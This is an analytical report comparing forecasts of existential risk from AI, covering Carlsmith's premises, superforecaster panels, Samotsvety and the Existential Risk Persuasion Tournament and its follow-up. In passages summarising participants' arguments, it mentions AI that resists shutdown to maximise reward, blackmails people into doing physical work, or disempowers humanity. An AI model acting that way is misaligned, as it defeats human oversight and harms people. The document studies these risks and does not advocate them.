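The FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started the project in 2022. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy took over with a $231,000 contract. The 21 superforecasters, ten of whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts, gave their first answers in September 2022, and the final round was in May 2023.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Median working alone | Final median | Final median against Carlsmith | Log-odds gap |
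|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% | 1.2 times higher | 0.8 |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% | 1.1 times higher | 0.8 |
| Misalignment | 40% | 50% | 58% | 1.5 times higher | 0.7 |
| High-impact failure | 65% | 30% | 25% | 2.6 times lower | 1.7 |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% | 8 times lower | 2.5 |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% | 2.4 times lower | 3.3 |

The superforecasters' final medians for the first three premises multiply to about 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. Their medians for the last three multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%. Products of medians are only a rough guide, but this difference is nearly fiftyfold. Replacing only Carlsmith's figure for misalignment with theirs would raise his total from 5.1% to 7.4%, while replacing only his figure for disempowerment would lower it to 0.6%.

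Between September and May, the medians moved further from Carlsmith's numbers on all six premises. The panel's membership and AI itself also changed over that period, so the discussion may not explain the shift. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, which may have raised people's estimates for the timelines premise. The panel's direct estimate of the overall risk nevertheless moved towards Carlsmith's, from 0.3% to 1%.

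### Disagreement inside the panel

The spreads and variance shares here are original calculations from individual first-round forecasts. They leave out one person's answers that were not definite numbers, such as "less than 0.5%" for disempowerment. The middle half is the range left after dropping the five lowest and five highest answers.

| Premise | Lowest to highest | Middle half | Ratio spread, middle half | Log-odds gap, middle half |
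|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 5% to 91.5% | 35% to 90% | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Incentives | 20% to 100% | 70% to 95% | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Misalignment | 5% to 100% | 40% to 70% | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| High-impact failure | 0.001% to 100% | 5% to 50% | 10 | 2.9 |
| Disempowerment | 0.0% to 70% | 1% to 29% | 29 | 3.7 |
| Catastrophe | 0.1% to 100% | 20% to 98% | 4.9 | 5.3 |

Measured in log-odds, the middle of the panel agreed more closely about misalignment than about any other premise. This partly depends on how many answers one drops. If one drops only the two highest and two lowest, as in the comparison of Carlsmith's reviewers, the answers on misalignment range from 10% to 95%. That is a log-odds gap of 5.1, about the same as for incentives, high-impact failure and disempowerment, while the gap for catastrophe is much wider, at 7.3. The ratio of the highest remaining answer to the lowest is still by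 far the largest for disempowerment (80) and high-impact failure (60), compared with 9.5 for misalignment.

Nineteen superforecasters gave a number above zero for every premise, so we can work out which premises explain the differences between their totals. As before, each total is the product of that person's six answers.

| Premise | Variance share, 19 superforecasters | Without the two lowest totals |
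|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 0% | 1% |
| Incentives | −2% | 0% |
| Misalignment | 3% | 15% |
| High-impact failure | 45% | 41% |
| Disempowerment | 33% | 32% |
| Catastrophe | 21% | 11% |

Estimates of misalignment explain very little of the disagreement here, partly because some people who thought misalignment almost certain still expected no disaster. One AI expert put misalignment, Carlsmith's third premise, at 100% and high-impact failure, his fourth, at 0.001%. A non-expert put both at 100%, so their estimates for the fourth premise differed by a factor of 100,000.

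The order of the top two premises is less certain. Without the four lowest totals, disempowerment comes first with 34%, followed by high-impact failure with 23% and misalignment with 16%. Misalignment trails here no matter how many of those low totals one removes, whereas among Carlsmith's reviewers it roughly tied with disempowerment once Thorstad was excluded.

The ten AI experts and eleven non-experts gave almost the same median for disempowerment, 13.5% and 15%, but differed more on the premises around it. The experts' median was higher for misalignment (65% against 40%) but lower for high-impact failure (13.5% against 40%) and catastrophe (20% against 96.5%). Knowledge of AI evidently did not make these forecasters more worried at every step, though the groups are so small that a few different recruits could have changed these medians a lot.

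### Why disempowerment might look unlikely by 2070

The deadline may explain part of the difference. The survey question was whether AI systems would disempower humanity by 2070, and the panel did not expect the most capable systems to arrive early. In the same project, the panel's final median forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, were a 12% chance by 2043 and a 40% chance by 2070. Powerful systems that arrived in the 2060s would have only a few years to cause a trillion dollars of damage and then take over.

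Good Judgment also asked about a later deadline. Assuming that AGI exists by 2070, the panel put the chance that losing control of it leads to existential catastrophe by 2200 at 6%. The panel's 1% overall estimate and 80% for timelines imply a chance of only about 1.3% by 2070 if APS systems become feasible. The extra time may account for some of the gap. The two questions also describe different systems, and the panel gave APS systems an 80% chance of existing by 2070 but AGI only 40%. Carlsmith accepted that the definitions differ, but doubted that they differ enough to explain those two estimates.

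The deadline can't explain the whole disagreement, though. Carlsmith's estimates imply about an 8% chance of catastrophe by 2070 if APS systems become feasible. That is higher than the panel's 6% for AGI, even though the panel's estimate covers an extra 130 years.

A more general argument is that none of the many technologies people have invented has wiped out humanity, so a forecaster who starts from that record will need strong evidence to give AI a high probability of doing so. One critic who has talked with several superforecasters about AI says they mainly offered this kind of argument. The critic replies that this is the wrong comparison, because a system that plans, understands its situation and outthinks people is more like a new, smarter species than a new kind of engine, and species that meet a smarter one have fared much worse than humanity has with its inventions.

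The answer depends mostly on which comparison a forecaster chooses, and neither is conclusive. No past technology made its own plans, so the record of past technologies is weak evidence about systems that do. The comparison with species assumes that AI systems would act for themselves and have interests opposed to ours, which is part of what the misalignment premise is meant to establish. A superforecaster who has already accepted that premise, as the question on disempowerment requires, has less reason to treat AI as an ordinary technology. Some of the panel may have found it hard to keep that premise in mind by the fifth question.

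### Is the last premise a forecast at all?

Carlsmith saw the catastrophe premise as substantially a question of philosophy and ethics. Two people could both expect AI systems to take control, keep humans comfortable and fill the galaxy with AI minds, yet disagree about whether this would be a terrible waste of humanity's future or a fine outcome. A good record of predicting elections or wars wouldn't give either of them special authority on that question, so Carlsmith was even less inclined to defer to the panel on this premise than on the others.

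The individual answers look more like two camps than guesses around a shared view. Of the 20 numerical answers, seven were 20% or lower, eleven were 75% or higher, and two were 50%. When opinion divides like this, a few people changing sides can move the median a long way, which may be why it fell from 76.5% to 40% between the rounds. This instability is also a reason not to read much into the catastrophe premise having the widest log-odds gap. The disagreement is real, but some of it is about what would be good, and some may come from people picturing different takeovers.

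Disempowerment is a better candidate for the main factual disagreement between Carlsmith and the panel, because people alive in 2070 could check whether humans still control anything important.

### Why Carlsmith changed his mind only a little

The results made Carlsmith somewhat more sceptical of his own view, but he did not move far towards the panel's numbers, because the forecasters' written arguments had not persuaded him. Without persuasive arguments, he was unsure how far to trust their numbers, especially on long-range questions, where their record is less proven. He also already knew that many thoughtful people put the risk lower than he did, and had partly taken this into account.

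Carlsmith recognised that the first reason is weaker than it looks. Two people can know the same arguments but weigh them differently, and good forecasters may succeed because they weigh arguments well. If so, their estimates could be informative even if their written reviews were unremarkable.

He also felt bound to make some adjustment by a rule of Bayesian reasoning. If higher numbers from the panel would have made him more worried, then lower numbers should make him less worried. How much less depends on what he expected beforehand. Suppose, to take invented figures, that he starts at 10%, thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the panel will be more worried than he is, and would go up to 14% if it were. His average estimate after seeing the results has to equal the 10% he started with:

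0.2 × 14% + 0.8 × x = 10%, so x = 9%.

Seeing the lower numbers should then move Carlsmith from 10% to 9%. The change should be smaller when the result is less surprising. He had not written down a prediction, but he thought he would have expected the superforecasters to come out lower.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters also gave lower probabilities of AI catastrophe than domain experts did. Nine of the eleven sceptics in the tournament's follow-up were superforecasters, according to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Carlsmith also noted that neither markets nor most academic economists seemed to expect the explosive growth he thought AI might bring.

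Critics of deferring to superforecasters point out that they have repeatedly underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks. Defenders answer that nobody has a proven record on a question that combines technology, regulation and how quickly people adopt AI. The benchmark record is a fair reason to discount the panel's dates for AGI. It bears less directly on disempowerment, but someone who underestimates what AI systems can do will probably also underestimate the systems' chances against humanity. Superforecasters have since come to expect more from AI. In *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, which follows the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, their most common forecast of AI's impact went from "technology of the decade" in the first wave to "technology of the century" in the eighth.

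### Another group of forecasters

Skilled forecasters do not always give low estimates. Samotsvety is a forecasting group started by Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland. Most of its forecasters had read Carlsmith's report, though some had only skimmed it or watched a presentation, and the group had discussed it section by section over several weekly meetings. Lifland, who was one of the report's reviewers, expected a lot of scepticism, but almost everyone gave at least a 5% chance that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity by 2070.

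Eleven members answered a wider set of questions in 2022. To combine their answers, Lifland dropped the highest and lowest, averaged the log-odds of the rest and converted the result back to a probability. The ranges below include the answers he dropped.

| Question | Combined forecast | Lowest to highest | Ratio spread | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 10% to 70% | 7 | 3.0 |
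| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 45% to 80% | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | 81% | 45% to 99.5% | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 4% to 98% | 24.5 | 7.1 |
| Takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 | 25% | 3% to 91.5% | 30.5 | 5.9 |

Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. None of the three arrival questions quite matches Carlsmith's timelines premise, which is about APS systems. The takeover question is closer to his argument and assumes that no other catastrophe happens before APS systems arrive.

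Samotsvety's members disagreed far more about whether AGI would cause an existential catastrophe than about whether it would arrive this century. They all gave AGI at least a 45% chance of arriving by 2100, but their estimates of the chance of catastrophe if it arrived by 2070 ranged from 4% to 98%. They disagreed more about whether AGI would arrive within the next 20 years, with the highest estimate seven times the lowest. Each member gave a single conditional probability of catastrophe, so we can't tell whether they disagreed about misalignment, high-impact failure or disempowerment.

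Samotsvety and Good Judgment's panel also disagreed more about whether AGI would lead to catastrophe than about when it would arrive. Samotsvety gave a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years, and the panel gave 12% by 2043. For AGI by 2100, the figures were 73% and 60%. For existential catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070, they were 38% and 6%. Samotsvety's question counted any catastrophe that AI causes, including through misuse, while the panel's counted only loss of control, so the true gap is probably somewhat smaller.

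Who belongs to each group also matters. Samotsvety recruited partly through friends, and many of its members had links to effective altruism, a movement where worry about AI is common. Lifland therefore calculated separate figures for the five members who had not been heavily involved in the movement before joining. They put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at 86%, slightly higher than the whole group did, but the chance of takeover at only 14% and of catastrophe given AGI at 23%. Five people are too few to generalize from, but even their 23% is nearly four times the panel's figure.

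## Did the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament turn on when AI arrives or on what it does?

Participants disagreed mostly about what AI will do, rather than when it will arrive. The tournament's AI experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 about eight times higher than its superforecasters did. Among participants who later answered a survey, the ratio was about nine, and it was still six when they assumed that AGI arrives by 2070. We can't tell from the tournament how much of the remaining disagreement was about misalignment, deployment or disempowerment, because nobody asked participants for a probability on each premise.

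### How the tournament worked

The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 32 of them in AI. The experts were volunteers, not a random sample, and about 42% of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants debated 59 questions over four months in 2022 and that most spent dozens of hours doing so.

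Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, described the tournament's four stages in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first forecast alone. They then revised their forecasts in teams of either superforecasters or experts from every field. In the third stage, the organisers merged these teams so that superforecasters and experts could argue with each other. Finally, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own again. Teammates voted on who had given the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners got cash prizes.

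The organisers could pay people for accuracy on questions with answers due by 2030, but not on questions about 2100. They used reciprocal scoring for the 2100 questions. Each participant gave a probability and then guessed what the superforecasters and the experts would say, with closer guesses earning a higher score. The hope is that trying to guess what well-informed people think will make participants consider the evidence carefully.

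The organisers had tested a version of this incentive on 1,500 members of the public, using short-range questions. People paid for predicting superforecasters' answers did about as well as people paid for accuracy, and both groups did better than people with no incentive. Nobody can run that test on questions about 2100. The published results also mainly use participants' own probabilities, which carried no payment.

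### How far apart the groups ended

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the final medians. Extinction here means fewer than 5,000 people survive, and catastrophe means more than 10% of humanity dies within five years.

| Outcome caused by AI | By | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% | 35 |
| Catastrophe | 2050 | 5% | 0.73% | 7 |
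| Catastrophe | 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 6 |
| Extinction | 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 200 |
| Extinction | 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 37 |
| Extinction | 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |

The ratios are smaller for later deadlines, so at least part of the disagreement is about how soon AI could do this much harm. Superforecasters might expect powerful AI to arrive later, to take longer to cause a disaster once it exists, or both.

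*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports that the two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other risk. Both put the probability of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%, so the experts weren't simply more worried about everything.

Participants who were good at reciprocal scoring tended to give lower risks. The best fifth of the superforecasters had a median of 0.088% for extinction by 2100, and the best fifth of the AI experts had a median of 0.24%. The experts' median is less than three times as high, but it comes from only five people. The scores may also favour superforecasters unfairly. Both groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts, and the superforecasters did better overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members often discuss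 forecasts with each other.

People disagreed much more within each group than is apparent from the two medians. Among the 88 superforecasters who answered the question about extinction by 2100, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. Nearly all of the 29 AI experts gave estimates between one in a thousand and near certainty. Thorstad's 0.00002% was very unusual among Carlsmith's reviewers, but at least a tenth of the superforecasters gave an even lower number. The comparison is rough because his number was for existential catastrophe by 2070.

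Some of this spread may come from how people handle very small probabilities. The organisers also surveyed the public, whose median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. When they showed the same people the odds of some rare events and asked again, the median dropped to one in 30 million. As of 2024 they had not tried this with the experts or superforecasters. If those groups are even roughly as sensitive to the format, the ratio of 8 between their medians could change a lot even if their views about AI stayed the same.

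### When each group expected AGI

The groups' forecasts of AI progress were much closer together. Hadshar's companion article on timelines gives their median dates for an advanced AI system, defined by a list of abilities that includes passing a two-hour Turing test against a determined questioner. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. This 14-year gap is small compared with individual forecasters' uncertainty. The superforecasters' median 90% range ran from 2035 to 2120, and the AI experts' from 2029 to 2100.

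Another question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 21% chance by 2050 and 75% by 2100, while the AI experts gave 46% and 87%, though only five of them answered. The experts' figure for 2100 is only 1.2 times the superforecasters', so disagreement about whether AGI will arrive this century can't explain much of the eightfold gap in their extinction estimates. Disagreement about when it will arrive could explain more, because AGI that arrived in 2045 would have 55 years to cause extinction by 2100, while AGI that arrived in 2085 would have only 15.

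### What happens if everyone assumes AGI

Between November 2022 and February 2023, the organisers sent participants a further survey with questions about the risk of extinction if AGI, or transformative AI, exists by 2070. They defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the world to a comparable degree. They counted transformative AI as having arrived if, in any year, the world economy grew to more than 115% of its previous peak.

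This assumption should make the two groups' answers equal if they disagreed only about timelines, and leave the ratio between their answers about the same if they disagreed only about what AI would do. The last column below is an original calculation of the share of the gap between the logarithms of the two medians that the assumption removes.

| Assumption | Extinction by | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio | Logged gap removed |
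|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2100 | 2% | 0.225% | 8.9 | – |
| AGI by 2070 | 2100 | 6% | 1% | 6 | 18% |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | 2100 | 3% | 1% | 3 | 50% |
| AGI by 2070 | 2200 | 7% | 3% | 2.3 | 61% |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | 2200 | 5% | 3% | 1.7 | 77% |

For example, the natural logarithm of 8.9 is 2.18 and that of 6 is 1.79. The assumption of AGI therefore lowers the logarithm by 0.39, or 18%. The first row gives the survey respondents' tournament forecasts. These are lower than the medians for all participants, so the respondents were somewhat less worried than the rest.

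Participants' answers about timelines provide a check on the 18%. The median probability of AGI by 2070 was 13% among superforecasters and 20% among AI experts, a ratio of 1.5. Multiplying each median by the group's estimate of extinction given AGI gives 0.13% and 1.2%, which differ by a factor of 9.2. On a log scale, timelines account for 19% of that difference.

The 50% for transformative AI is less reliable. Superforecasters put extinction by 2100 at 1% under either assumption, so the whole difference between 18% and 50% comes from the experts, whose median was 6% assuming AGI and 3% assuming transformative AI. Only 23 experts answered these questions, so a few different answers could have changed either median substantially.

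Many people also seem to have ignored the definition. The experts gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2070, but in the same survey their median for growth of exactly this size by 2100 was 5%. The second number should have been at least as high as the first, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The superforecasters made the same mistake on a smaller scale, with 3.8% and 3%.

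Even a consistent answer about transformative AI would depend on more than timelines. AI could be able to transform the economy while regulation or slow adoption keeps growth below 15%. Karger considers growth one of the strongest disagreements in the tournament and an important reason why the groups differ on risk. In the tournament, the five experts who also answered the later survey gave a 25% chance of 15% growth by 2100, compared with about 3% for the superforecasters. But five is a small sample, and 23 experts gave a 5% chance in the survey, which suggests a much smaller disagreement.

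Moving the deadline from 2100 to 2200 reduces the gap more than assuming AGI does. If AGI arrives by 2070, the extra century triples the superforecasters' estimate but raises the experts' only from 6% to 7%. Many superforecasters apparently think that AGI could cause extinction but would probably need more than 30 years to do it. This disagreement is also about timing, specifically how quickly AI systems could gain power and how long people could hold them back. Those questions fall under Carlsmith's premises on high-impact failure and disempowerment, not his timelines premise. The survey had no question about extinction by 2200 without assuming AGI, so it is unclear how much the later deadline alone would reduce the gap.

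These results depend on measuring the gap as a ratio. In percentage points, the gap between the estimates for 2100 grows from about 1.8 to 5 when AGI is assumed. The survey answers were also one-off estimates, made without team discussion or rewards for accuracy, and the organisers did not define extinction, although they had in the tournament. Medians of different questions also need not be consistent with each other. The result is good evidence that timelines did not explain all of the disagreement, but the exact shares could easily be wrong.

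### What the teams argued about

Each team summarized its members' main arguments. In Hadshar's overview of these summaries, the two core topics on AI are whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it would have a plausible way to kill so many people. The other four topics are whether AI would have incentives to cause a catastrophe, whether it would emerge suddenly, whether it would be misaligned, and whether people would give it power.

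Misalignment comes fifth on this list, but that understates how much people discussed it. Under the heading of incentives, teams argued that, to maximise its reward, an AI might stop people from shutting it down or use up resources that humans need. Carlsmith would count both under misalignment. Karger's description of the debates starts with alignment, then moves to the pace of progress and whether people would deploy dangerous systems. He warned that any such description depends on how his staff read and condensed an enormous amount of text, so the order of topics is weak evidence about which premise mattered most.

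On alignment, the less worried participants pointed out that safety research was growing and that AI systems might help with it. Others replied that AI was advancing faster than safety research, and that developers might get only a few attempts to align a very powerful system. The teams also disagreed about whether people would put AI in charge of critical systems. Some expected governments and companies to see the danger and refuse, while others expected them to do it for the sake of efficiency.

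Many of the arguments about AI killing people concerned whether it would kill everyone. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that about ten thousand people belong to uncontacted tribes, twice the maximum number of survivors under the question. Another argued that an AI would have no more reason to hunt down remote villagers than to exterminate the world's raccoons. The more worried participants replied that an AI could use engineered diseases, nuclear war, attacks on supply chains and technologies nobody has thought of yet. One team imagined an AI that kills people without trying to, by removing oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding.

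The experts and superforecasters disagreed mostly about whether AI would kill a tenth of humanity this century, and much less about whether such a catastrophe would lead to extinction. Their median probabilities of catastrophe differed by a factor of 5.6. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe suggests that the experts gave an AI catastrophe about a 25% chance of ending in extinction, while the superforecasters gave it about 18%, a difference of only a factor of 1.4. These two percentages are rough because they combine medians.

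Carlsmith's disempowerment premise doesn't require extinction either. An AI that controlled every government and factory could leave the tribes alone, and humanity would still have lost power. The difficulty of killing the last few thousand people is a good reason to give extinction a low probability, but it has almost no bearing on the probability of disempowerment.

One participating superforecaster guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact this century came from different views of how powerful AI would become. Many of the others suspected that recent progress was another round of hype, like earlier ones that had ended in disappointment. This disagreement affects estimates of both timelines and disempowerment, since someone who expects weaker AI will expect AGI later and think humans have a better chance of resisting it.

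### Did people engage with each other's arguments?

Some participants complained that others made little effort and weren't open-minded. Karger, who followed the debates, found some of them excellent, while others reminded him of two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. In one kind of exchange, an expert would cite the risk estimates in the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, a superforecaster would dismiss them as one person's opinion, and the discussion would stall.

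The format didn't help participants persuade each other. They typed their arguments on a website, had dozens of questions to cover, and met the other group only after weeks of work with their own. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Karger would now ask fewer questions and give the debates more structure. But he pointed out that one can always say participants should have spent longer on a topic, and that these participants had spent more time on it than those in earlier studies.

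The groups moved a little closer on extinction from AI. The AI experts' median estimate fell from 6%, when participants were working alone at the start, to 3% by the end. The superforecasters' median also fell, from 0.5% to 0.38%, so the ratio between the groups shrank from 12 to 8. Karger was wary of crediting persuasion, since participants were also following the news about AI during those months. In the institute's 2023 follow-up, where a smaller group spent weeks only on AI, neither side moved substantially towards the other.

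*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, by Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), offers another possible explanation for the lack of agreement: people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, especially when the answer is too far off to prove them wrong. The strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

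The first of these findings can also be explained without bias. Two people can agree about the next few years of AI progress and still disagree about what much more powerful systems would do. We would expect this if the main disagreement is about the later premises. Bias is a better explanation for people overestimating how worried others are.

### Who was right about AI so far

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's short-range questions were known. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong…?*, both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened. The first three rows are tests of language models.

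| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual participants in both groups failed to beat a simple formula that extends current trends. More accurate people didn't give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-term risk, so short-range accuracy helps little in deciding whose estimate of extinction to trust.

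The AI results count against the superforecasters' timelines. They gave AGI by 2070 a 13% chance, and should probably raise that number given how much AI progress surprised them within three years. But the survey answers suggest that this alone would not bring their estimate of extinction risk close to the experts'. If we treat the medians as one person's views, adopting the experts' 20% for AGI would raise the superforecasters' estimate only from 0.225% to about 0.29%. Even certainty about AGI by 2070 would raise it only to 1%, half the experts' estimate, which did not assume AGI.

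The benchmark results also have some bearing on disempowerment, but they are much weaker evidence about misalignment, because a high score in mathematics doesn't show whether a system would seek power against its developers' wishes. More results are due in 2030, including whether Bostrom has said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that he would, and the AI experts 9%.

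## What did sceptics and worried experts disagree about after weeks of discussion?

Both groups expected powerful AI by 2100, but they disagreed about how long it would then take to become far more capable than people, whether it would have a reason to kill everyone, and whether it could. Their answers don't show which disagreement was widest, because the questions about extinction combined all three.

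### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its follow-up to the tournament in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The eleven sceptics, mostly superforecasters, had each given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%.

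Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This was defined as either extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read, argued on a forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's views.

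The median sceptic's risk estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously that spring. By the end, both groups could summarise each other's best arguments fairly well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle to agreement.

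The sceptics also disagreed widely among themselves. Their final estimates ran from 0.0001% to 2%, a ratio of 20,000, while the concerned group's ran from 2.4% to 55%, a ratio of 23. In log-odds, the most and least worried sceptics were 9.9 apart, nearly twice the 5.3 between the two groups' medians.

### Answers that stand in for premises

Nobody gave a probability for each of Carlsmith's premises, but some of the questions they did answer are similar. Most of the answers below are from a survey that one of the participants suggested. "Powerful AI" means AI that outperforms people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The log-odds gaps were calculated for this report, and the ratios for extinction use unrounded medians.

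| Question | Sceptics' median | Concerned median | Ratio | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI exists by 2100 | 90% | 88% | 1.02 | 0.2 |
| Powerful AI exists by 2100 but is not widely deployed | 20.4% | 4% | 5.1 | 1.8 |
| World economy grows more than 15% in a year by 2070 | 2% | 43% | 21.5 | 3.6 |
| AI intentionally causes extinction by 2100 | 0.02% | 12% | 800 | 6.8 |
| AI unintentionally causes extinction by 2100 | 0.01% | 3% | 300 | 5.7 |
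| People use AI to cause extinction by 2100 | 0.03% | 0.5% | 18 | 2.9 |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 | – | – |

Disagreement about deployment explains less of the gap in catastrophe estimates than its fivefold ratio suggests. The sceptics gave a 90% chance of powerful AI and a 20.4% chance that it exists without wide deployment, which leaves about 70% for widely deployed powerful AI. The same subtraction gives 84% for the concerned group. These figures differ by a factor of only 1.2, while the groups' final estimates of existential catastrophe differ by a factor of 167. Subtracting medians is a rough method, but the error would have to be very large for deployment to explain most of that gap.

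The 800-fold difference on intentional extinction doesn't show how much the two groups disagree about misalignment, because the estimates also depend on whether AI would have the means to kill everyone and whether people would fail to stop it. The sceptics' median was 0.015% before rounding. One person could reach that number by giving a 1% chance that AI has a reason to kill everyone and a 1.5% chance that it then succeeds, while another could reach it with 50% and 0.03%. Their survey answers would be identical even though they disagree sharply about misalignment.

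One sceptic, Gus (all the participants' names are aliases), did give a separate number for goals, putting the chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction at 15%. Gus suspected that a few other sceptics would find this high. Gus's estimate of existential catastrophe was 0.5%, which implies a probability of only about 3% for the other steps combined, so more of Gus's optimism came from those steps than from the AI's goals.

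The unintentional cases are no easier to classify. One of the survey's examples was profit-maximising AI systems releasing so much carbon dioxide that Earth becomes mostly uninhabitable. That could happen without any system seeking power, and would then fall outside Carlsmith's argument.

Participants also estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period. The median was 1% for the sceptics and 32% for the concerned group. This is a 32-fold difference, compared with the earlier 167-fold difference, which makes the gap about a third smaller on a log scale. The groups therefore disagreed partly about how hard it would be to kill the last survivors, but mostly about whether AI would cause a disaster on anything like this scale.

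### Four areas of disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues found that most of the written arguments about existential catastrophe fell into four areas:

- whether AI will become capable enough by 2100;
- whether goals that give AI a reason to kill everyone are rare or common;
- whether killing everyone will remain very hard;
- whether society will respond adequately to the danger.

Only the disagreement about goals matches Carlsmith's misalignment premise. The disagreements about how hard it would be to kill everyone and whether society would respond adequately mostly concern his premises about high-impact failure and disempowerment. The list doesn't show which disagreement mattered most, because nobody measured how much each contributed to the gap between the two groups.

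### Powerful AI and far more powerful AI

The sceptics gave powerful AI a 90% chance of existing by 2100, but their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force in the world was 2450, when AI would dominate people at least as much as people dominated other species in 2023. Three of the eleven sceptics said this would never happen. "Timelines" therefore covers two questions. The groups agreed on when AI will match people at most mental work, but not on when it will far surpass them.

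In follow-up calls, sceptics gave two reasons why progress might take centuries. AI might do 95% of mental tasks and still need people for the rest, much as self-driving cars have struggled with the last few unusual situations. It might also remain clumsy, because moving around and handling objects is often harder for machines than tasks people consider intellectual, a pattern called Moravec's paradox. The concerned group replied that AI wouldn't need robots if it could pay, persuade or blackmail people into doing the physical work.

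The groups also argued about whether human-level AI would quickly build much better AI. Kim, a sceptic, pointed out that books helped people make more books, and trucks carried parts for more trucks, without causing runaway growth. Kim also doubted that a lack of researchers was holding AI back, since Google could afford to hire many more and chose not to. Xander, from the concerned group, answered that talented researchers are hard to find and slow to train, whereas a company could run huge numbers of AI researchers cheaply. Dean, another sceptic, replied that the company would still have to build the data centres.

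As in the tournament, some of this disagreement about timing belongs under Carlsmith's disempowerment premise, because the speed of progress after human-level AI determines how long people have to notice a problem and respond.

Sceptics and concerned participants also disagreed about economic growth. The highest probability any sceptic gave to a year of 15% growth by 2070 was 11.2%, while the lowest any concerned participant gave was 15%. Participants also disagreed about what such growth would mean for the risk. Ten would become more worried, eight would become less worried, and four would not change their estimates.

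Vincent, in the concerned group, put the risk at 60% with this growth and about 14% without it, reasoning that an AI able to transform the economy could probably also do terrible damage. Stella, in the same group, put it at 1% with the growth and about 20% without it. The question excluded growth produced by AI outside human control, so Stella took the growth as a sign that people had learned to control very powerful systems. Changing a sceptic's mind about growth would therefore not necessarily bring them closer to the concerned group on risk.

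### Do they agree in the long run?

The survey also covered a broader set of bad outcomes caused by AI or its misuse: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a world in which people in the typical country rate their lives below 4 out of 10.

| When the first of these outcomes occurs | Sceptics' median | Concerned median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
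| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 70% | 60% |

Over a thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of a bad outcome and the concerned group 40%. These estimates are much closer than those for existential catastrophe before 2100, which differ by a factor of 167. Most of the narrowing comes from counting less extreme outcomes rather than from allowing more time, because the two groups' estimates of a bad outcome before 2100 differ by a factor of only 4.6.

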